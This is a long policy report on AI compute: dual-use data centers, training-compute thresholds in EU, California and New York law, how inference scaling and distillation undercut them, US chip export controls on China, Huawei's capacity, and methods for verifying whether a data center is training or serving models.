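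The biggest announcements fit the same pattern, but they describe future capacity. OpenAI's Georgia site will receive its power in stages from 2028 to 2032, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). Small sites attract less attention, so announcements probably understate how many companies are building. Liu and colleagues see growing demand for regional data centers in the United States and China. However, China Mobile has put a large inference cluster in Gansu, far from the biggest cities.

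### Sites that can do either job

An owner can't know how much training or inference a new building will do over its life. If the building lasts 15 years and GPUs last five, it will hold three generations of chips. At OpenAI, serving went from about a quarter of compute spending to about half in one year. If a site can handle both training and inference, its owner can change the split without building again. Serving chips can also do other work at night, and the operator can pause research jobs when the grid runs short of power.

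The owner of a data center built for both training and inference pays for some equipment that one of the two doesn't need. Only training needs a fast network across the whole site and protection against synchronized power swings. Inference needs more CPUs than training does and, usually, more reliable service.

If these additions raise the yearly cost of a serving site by 15%, they pay for themselves when the site does 15% more useful work, for example by keeping its chips busy 86% of the time instead of 75%. On the day DeepSeek described, filling every quiet hour would have added at most 23% to the work its servers did, so an owner who expected only that benefit shouldn't pay more than 23% extra. Being able to change the split years later could justify paying more, but the value of that option depends on how uncertain the owner is about future demand.

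Specialized chips reduce this flexibility. Groq's chips can only do inference, so a lab that moves its capacity to training has to leave them idle. The Rubin GPUs beside them can do either job. An owner who follows Huang's advice to add Groq chips to only part of a site would therefore also waste less equipment if demand for very fast answers fell.

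## Laws that count training compute

The European Union, California and New York have laws that place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. None of these laws counts the compute used to run a model after its release. A developer can therefore make a model more capable by using more compute for inference without bringing it closer to a threshold.

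### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Laws select models by training compute because developers can work it out in advance. Regulators would ideally select models by how dangerous they are, but no one knows how dangerous a model is until it has been built and tested. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that training compute combines a model's parameters and training examples into one number that is fairly easy to estimate. Labs also have to reserve chips before a large run, so they know by then whether the model will pass a threshold.

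Training compute also roughly tracks capability. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks. Some leading models are exceptions, such as GPT-5, which took less training compute than the older and weaker GPT-4.5.

A high threshold exempts small developers. At 30% utilization, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 9.3 million H100-hours, or about $28 million at Spheron's November 2026 price. Few universities or start-ups can spend that on one model, and 10²⁶ FLOP would cost ten times as much. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

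### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission puts a model in this category if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends.

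California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the law's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same threshold and revenue test as California's law. It requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a model when releasing it and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also publish a risk plan and summarize their risk assessments.

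| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million, for most duties | More than $500 million, for most duties |
| In effect | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

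Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the state's penalties, which are far smaller than the EU's. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, an EU fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August the Commission has been able to use its full powers, which include evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines. Amendments that took effect in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

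The American laws are less secure. A Biden administration order that required companies to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP has been rescinded. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the Trump administration wants federal legislation instead of a patchwork of state laws. Congress could therefore still override both states' laws.

### How inference weakens the proxy

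A finished model's training compute is fixed, but its performance depends on how much computing it does for each task. For example, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero could use its neural network to choose a move at once, or call the network thousands of times to search through possible continuations. The same network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional player, and 5,185 with it. On the usual rating formula, the version without search would beat the version with it about once in 200,000 games.

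Language models can gain from writing more tokens, using tools or working in groups, as Anthropic's multi-agent research system does. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how cheap a large gain can be:

- **Score.** Its AIME 2024 result rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as its answers grew longer.
- **Training cost.** Training V3, the model it started from, took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning added less than 4% to the chip-hours. The total is about a third of the EU's threshold.
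- **Inference cost.** An answer at the final limit of 65,536 tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, not counting attention. At the cost estimated earlier for a busy 96-GPU cluster, writing it costs less than 2 cents.

Some of R1-Zero's improvement came from the training itself, so this example, unlike AlphaGo Zero, doesn't isolate the effect of longer answers. But it shows that a model well below the threshold can improve greatly with almost no increase in training compute.

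Toby Ord uses an exchange rate from Epoch AI's survey of training and inference to estimate how far inference compute could substitute for training compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. If the rate held over four tenfold increases, 10,000 times the inference compute would be equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times the training compute. Ord's hypothetical example falls within this range, with a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP using 10,000 times as much inference compute to match one trained on 1,000 times as much compute, or 10²⁷ FLOP.

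The compute needed to close such a gap depends on how many answers someone needs. If an ordinary answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, each boosted answer takes 10¹⁸. A thousand boosted answers take 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the small model's training compute. A billion would take 10²⁷, as much as training the large model. The method is therefore a poor way to run a popular product but could suit someone who wants a few answers about making a weapon. Ord notes that current methods often reach a plateau that extra compute cannot overcome, which limits the risk.

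Distillation weakens the proxy in another way, because a small model can learn abilities that took far more compute to develop. In the earlier example, training the 100-billion-parameter teacher takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. Training the 10-billion-parameter student on the same amount of text takes a tenth of that.

### Inference at deployment and inference in training

Ord described the wider consequences in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and revised the argument later that year in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, published by the research organization GovAI. These consequences depend on whether labs use the extra inference to answer customers or to train better models.

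If labs use the extra compute to serve customers, training thresholds become less accurate, but some risks fall. A lab that needs 100 times as much inference per task can run only 1% as many tasks on the same chips, so a new model has less immediate effect on the world. Stolen models are also worth less, because the thief still has to pay for the inference. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do, which would give governments some time to study them.

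If labs instead use the extra inference for training, the EU counts it toward its total. DeepMind improved AlphaGo Zero this way, by training the network to predict the moves its own search had chosen, running the search again with the better network, and repeating the cycle. Ord thinks a similar process might work for language models but wrote in October 2025 that no lab had yet shown that it does. A lab that succeeded could improve its best model quickly without outsiders knowing.

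Ord argues that the EU's threshold gives little protection against such secrecy, because it requires oversight only when a company puts a model on the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may still cover models they never release publicly. The law is unclear because the Commission expects notice before training ends if a developer can foresee passing the threshold, yet the Act's definition leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

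New York deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This requirement could matter a great deal as labs have AI agents do more of their research.

### What counts toward the total

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment. The American definitions are much shorter and include the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains for California.

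| Use of compute | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Rollouts | Probably counts, even if discarded | Probably counts; discarded ones not addressed |
| Writing synthetic data | Counts, even if discarded, unless the data is public | Not addressed |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Excluded | Not addressed |
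| Training a separate model to score answers | Excluded | Not addressed |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Excluded | Not addressed |
| Serving customers | Excluded | Not included |

The Commission's annex on counting clearly covers parameter updates and the generation of private training data, including text the developer throws away. It doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but rollouts seem to count as generated training data. For the lab in the earlier example, which generates 40 attempts at each problem and trains on four, leaving out generation would put the count at less than a quarter of the compute the run used.

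Whether reinforcement learning counts as training compute also matters in the United States. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP to refine Grok 4 after pretraining, which would be roughly enough to reach the state thresholds on its own.

The rules for synthetic data can change a model's legal status. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter teacher writes all 20 trillion tokens for its student:

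- Writing the text takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training takes 1.2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 5.2 × 10²⁴. The student is under the EU's threshold.
- If the developer discards two-thirds of what the teacher writes, it has to generate 60 trillion tokens. The total rises to 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is over.
- If the developer keeps all the text and makes it public, only the 1.2 × 10²⁴ for training counts.

The teacher's training is left out in each case. The Commission excludes public data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other text on the internet, but on a literal reading a lab could lower its compute total by publishing its data. A lab that distills its own model might still have duties for the student. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation among the techniques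 that make the boundaries hard to draw.

When one company modifies another's model, the Commission generally holds the modifying company responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could add 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ and stay below that limit. If the company didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the limit would be a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the same modification would generally make the company responsible for the modified model.

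New York's wording is harder to apply to modified models. It counts the compute used for the original training run and for later changes, but a "frontier developer" must itself have used enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that lightly modifies someone else's frontier model probably doesn't qualify.

Developers can estimate the EU total from chip-hours or from the model's design, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. It offers the formula 6 × parameters × tokens only for some models that use all their parameters at once. The earlier example model, shaped like Kimi K2.6, would be over the threshold if the formula were applied to all its parameters, but is well under it when only active parameters are counted.

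### A first filter, and what could go with it

Some researchers think these problems undermine the whole approach. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds are shortsighted because they ignore improvements made during inference and assume a stable link between training compute and capability. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list heavy use of inference among four ways to get around a threshold, but they want to repair thresholds rather than drop them.

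The main defense of compute thresholds is that lawmakers need an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls this role an initial filter, and describes compute as too imperfect a measure of risk to determine by itself which safeguards a model needs. A filter that misses some risky models can still be useful if regulators have another way to find them.

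The EU considers a model's capabilities as well as its training compute. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It could in principle use this power on a small model that performs far better with heavy inference. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it isn't among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence. Promising good safeguards isn't enough, because the Commission considers the risk to exist even if the developer is managing it.

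California and New York consider both training compute and the developer's revenue. The revenue test keeps one large run from subjecting a small company to the full set of duties. But revenue is a poor guide to risk at a new lab. A start-up with no sales could raise enough from investors to spend $280 million on a training run and still not have to publish a risk plan. New York first tried a spending test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, which would have included this start-up.

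That original text also came closer to dealing with inference and distillation. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if their final training run cost more than $5 million. It required developers to describe how they would test whether a model could be "executed with increased computational resources" in a way that raised the risk of serious harm. The 2026 rewrite removed the rule on distilled models and dropped extra compute from the list of what a risk plan must cover.

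Testing models with a large inference budget seems the most useful addition for leading labs. Their biggest models exceed the thresholds anyway, so the main danger is that tests limited to short answers understate what the models can do. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice requires developers to account for inference compute. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act. In California and New York, large developers must assess dangerous capabilities under their own published plans, which leaves them considerable freedom over how thoroughly they test a model.

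Ord also considers a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, for models trained to use a lot of inference. None of the three laws has such a threshold. It would catch more models like R1-Zero, but it would require regulators to decide what counts as training for heavy inference and add to the already growing number of covered models. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

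The Commission can raise its threshold to keep that number manageable, but this would also exempt more models that can become dangerous with enough inference. The Commission would then have to find those models by other means. *California SB 53* (2025) leaves the same problem for later, acknowledging that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

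## Chip controls and checking what a data center computes

Training compute affects which models a country can build, and inference compute affects how many copies it can run. Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit both in China by controlling exports of AI chips. An international agreement that limited only training would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to tell training from inference inside a data center.

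### From chips to agents

A country can benefit from a model it didn't train by downloading an open-weight model and running as many copies as its chips allow. Companies might use the copies to write software, laboratories to plan experiments, and an army to sort satellite images or intercepted messages. Since agents now do some AI research, inference capacity also helps a country train its next models.

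Take 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Liu and colleagues report that a service running DeepSeek's R1 on these chips wrote 1,920 tokens per second per chip while giving each user 20, so one chip could serve 96 users at once. The other assumptions are invented:

- Half the chips write output, and the rest read input or wait for busy hours. The 50,000 writing chips could serve 4.8 million chat users at once.
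- Agents have much longer sessions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware benchmark, replays coding sessions that grow beyond 100,000 tokens. If storing and reading this much text cuts the number of users per chip to a tenth, 480,000 agents could write at once.
- Agents also wait for tools. If each one writes only half the time, the chips could support 960,000 agents.

Working around the clock, these agents would put in as many hours as about 4 million people with 40-hour-a-week jobs. With a model that needed four times as much chip time per token, there would be only 240,000 agents.

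### How the H20 stayed under the limit

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A November 2023 rule changed the limits for exports to China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The main limit was a TPP of 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack their computing power into a small area. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for Chinese customers, to stay below these limits.

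| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB per second | 4 TB per second |

The limits did not cover memory speed, which matters most when a model generates output. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, an H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read the parameters for each output token. An H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds, so it would generate output faster for a single user.

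The H20 loses this advantage as more users share the chip. The arithmetic for each user's token takes about 0.07 milliseconds on an H100 and 0.47 on an H20. Ignoring the caches, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 300 users on the H100 and 37 on the H20. Pretraining and reading long prompts depend mostly on arithmetic, so the H100 can do them up to 6.7 times as fast as the H20. The H20 was therefore poor for pretraining but good for serving, and it could also generate rollouts for reinforcement learning.

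In early 2025, SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* noted that Nvidia kept raising its H20 production targets, even though the H20 earned lower margins than the restricted chips.

### The rules since then

In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its second fiscal quarter, which ended that July.

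In January 2026, BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Compute Law Blog. The H200 meets both limits, while Nvidia's B300 exceeds both. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) also caps shipments of a product to China at half of what US customers receive.

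These rules covered chip shipments but not rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Chinese companies could therefore use restricted chips in other countries' data centers. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, puts this remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

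A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know advanced chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

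The threshold equals about 760 H100s. With 760 chips of similar speed, repeating the training run for DeepSeek's V3 would take about five months. But DeepSeek used an average of about 1,800 chips to serve its customers in February 2025. Serving a popular model can therefore exceed the threshold even when training it would not. The threshold also counts only arithmetic, which is the weakness that the H20 exposed. An H200 therefore counts the same as an H100, although its memory is about 43% faster.

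| Rule | What it limits | Training or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Chip limits, November 2023 | Arithmetic speed, total and per unit of chip area | Both, but weak on inference |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Computing power abroad, with an added clause on "Advanced AI Training" | Both, with extra limits on training |
| H20 license, April 2025 | Memory and interconnect bandwidth | Mainly inference |
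| H200 policy, January 2026 | Arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and volume | Both |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Total arithmetic speed provided to Chinese companies | Both |

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to treating training separately from inference. SemiAnalysis warned that the rule would require cloud companies to monitor clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs to make sure Chinese customers weren't building frontier models on them. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it. The new rule mentions one use of compute, in what Morrison Foerster calls a "commercial recommender exception". Anyone enforcing that exception might have to distinguish recommendation systems from other work.

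### What China can run on its own chips

Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's in performance for writing output than for training. Epoch AI compares Huawei's newest Ascend chip, the 950, with Nvidia's B300. The B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations per second, but its memory is only twice as fast as the 950DT's, the version for work that depends on memory speed. At a guessed price of $20,000 for the 950DT and about $40,000 for the B300, the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei designed the other version, the 950PR, for reading prompts, probably because Huawei could get plenty of slower memory but very little fast memory.

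Liu and colleagues report 1,920 tokens per second for the older 910C, close to the 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for Nvidia's H800. This suggests that Huawei can serve a large model at a useful speed by connecting many chips closely. It doesn't show that the chips are equal, because the two services may have had different request lengths and speed targets.

Supply is a bigger problem. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The longer Epoch AI report puts Huawei's output at 1.5 million Ascend chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's at 23 million H100-equivalents. If Huawei had to rely only on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

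Domestic chips could probably handle China's March 2026 volume if they did little else. That volume was 140 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.6 billion per second. Processing it would keep about 450,000 Ascend chips busy all the time, assuming that one token in nine is output, every request runs on a model like R1, nothing is cached, and the chips read input as fast as DeepSeek's H800s. Huawei made an estimated 800,000 chips in 2025. Ten times the volume would take 4.5 million chips, about twice what Huawei is likely to have made in 2025 and 2026 combined. Huawei has already shelved the global launch of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeds supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

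Chinese labs also train on domestic chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. But in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips has more bugs and worse documentation.

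### The Horinger data center

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing power in three steps:

- They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images. The heat these units can remove implies that four densely cooled buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.
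- They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapor above a cooling tower and colored traces left by moving fans. Three of the four seemed to be in operation.
- They used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside, assuming four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power for the running chips at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. This is nearly twice the power per H100-equivalent implied by Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

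One site can't show how much compute the country has. Huawei's documents describe its servers at Horinger as designed for both training and inference, and satellite images don't show which the servers are doing.

### The dispute over distillation

Chinese labs can also benefit from American chips without renting them, by distilling American models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

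The two sides also disagree about how much distillation helps. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

Limits on chips would do little to stop it. MiniMax's exchanges with Claude came to about 10 billion output tokens, by the earlier estimate. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its H800s, generating that many tokens takes about 1,500 chip-hours, or about two hours on 760 chips.

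### Signals that separate training from serving

If several countries agreed to stop large training runs but continued to serve existing models, inspectors would first have to find the large data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using records from equipment suppliers, public information, and checks of building designs for hidden rooms. Inspectors would then have to learn what each site's chips were doing.

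| Signal | Large pretraining run | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Groups of chips exchange proposed changes to the model at every step | Copies of the model exchange very little |
| Power | Rises and falls across the site every few seconds or faster | Changes mainly with the time of day |
| Memory | Holds the parameters and several extra values for updating each one | Holds the parameters and caches that come and go with requests |

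Training can produce far more network traffic than inference. The GB200 rack in the earlier model handles about 3.6 million input and output tokens per second, or about 14 megabytes of text per second at four bytes per token. If the same rack were helping to train a 500-gigabyte model and sent an update of that size every 20 seconds, its traffic would average 25 gigabytes per second, more than 1,000 times as much. The gap is smaller when an inference provider uses separate chips for reading prompts and writing responses, because the caches have to move between them.

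Power readings are less intrusive, since inspectors don't need to see any code or data. But equipment that protects the grid from rapid swings also smooths the readings at the grid connection, so inspectors would learn more from a meter beside the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says only that measurements such as power draw "may" allow inspectors to distinguish development from deployment, and warns that developers increasingly spread training over many smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic and cites three earlier studies that classified computing jobs successfully. Success in a study may not carry over to an agreement in which violations are rare. If a method is right 95% of the time and inspectors apply it to 1,000 sites, five of which are training, it will flag about five real cases and 50 false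 ones. The method would help inspectors choose sites to examine more closely, but a flag would be weak proof of a violation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes a list of approved activity patterns, such as a particular Llama model answering requests on 128 H100s. An operator would show that its chips' activity matched one of them. Inspectors would need temporary access to the code to establish each pattern, but could use harmless data. According to the paper, a model should produce much the same chip activity whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity, so the operator could keep sensitive requests private.

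Inspectors could also have the operator record its jobs, then rerun a random sample of them on trusted machines and compare the results. If 1% of the recorded jobs were falsely described and rerunning them always revealed this, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of the data center. Small differences between chips can change a model's output, so inspectors would need to allow for some mismatch. This method can't reveal work on chips that the operator never declared.

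### Why reinforcement learning blurs the signals

A chip generating rollouts is running a model, so its power, memory use and network traffic look much like those of a chip serving customers. In the earlier example of a lab with 3,000 chips for rollouts and 1,000 for updates, a method that classifies chips by their activity could mistake three-quarters of the training run's chips for chips serving customers.

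Inspectors might notice that chips generating rollouts receive new parameters much more often than serving chips normally do, or that they answer the same question many times. Synthetic data is harder to identify, because only its later use distinguishes it from an answer to a customer. The approved-pattern method would miss this because it protects privacy by not showing inspectors what the requests are about. To enforce a limit that covered rollouts and synthetic data, inspectors would also need records of who requested the output and where it went.
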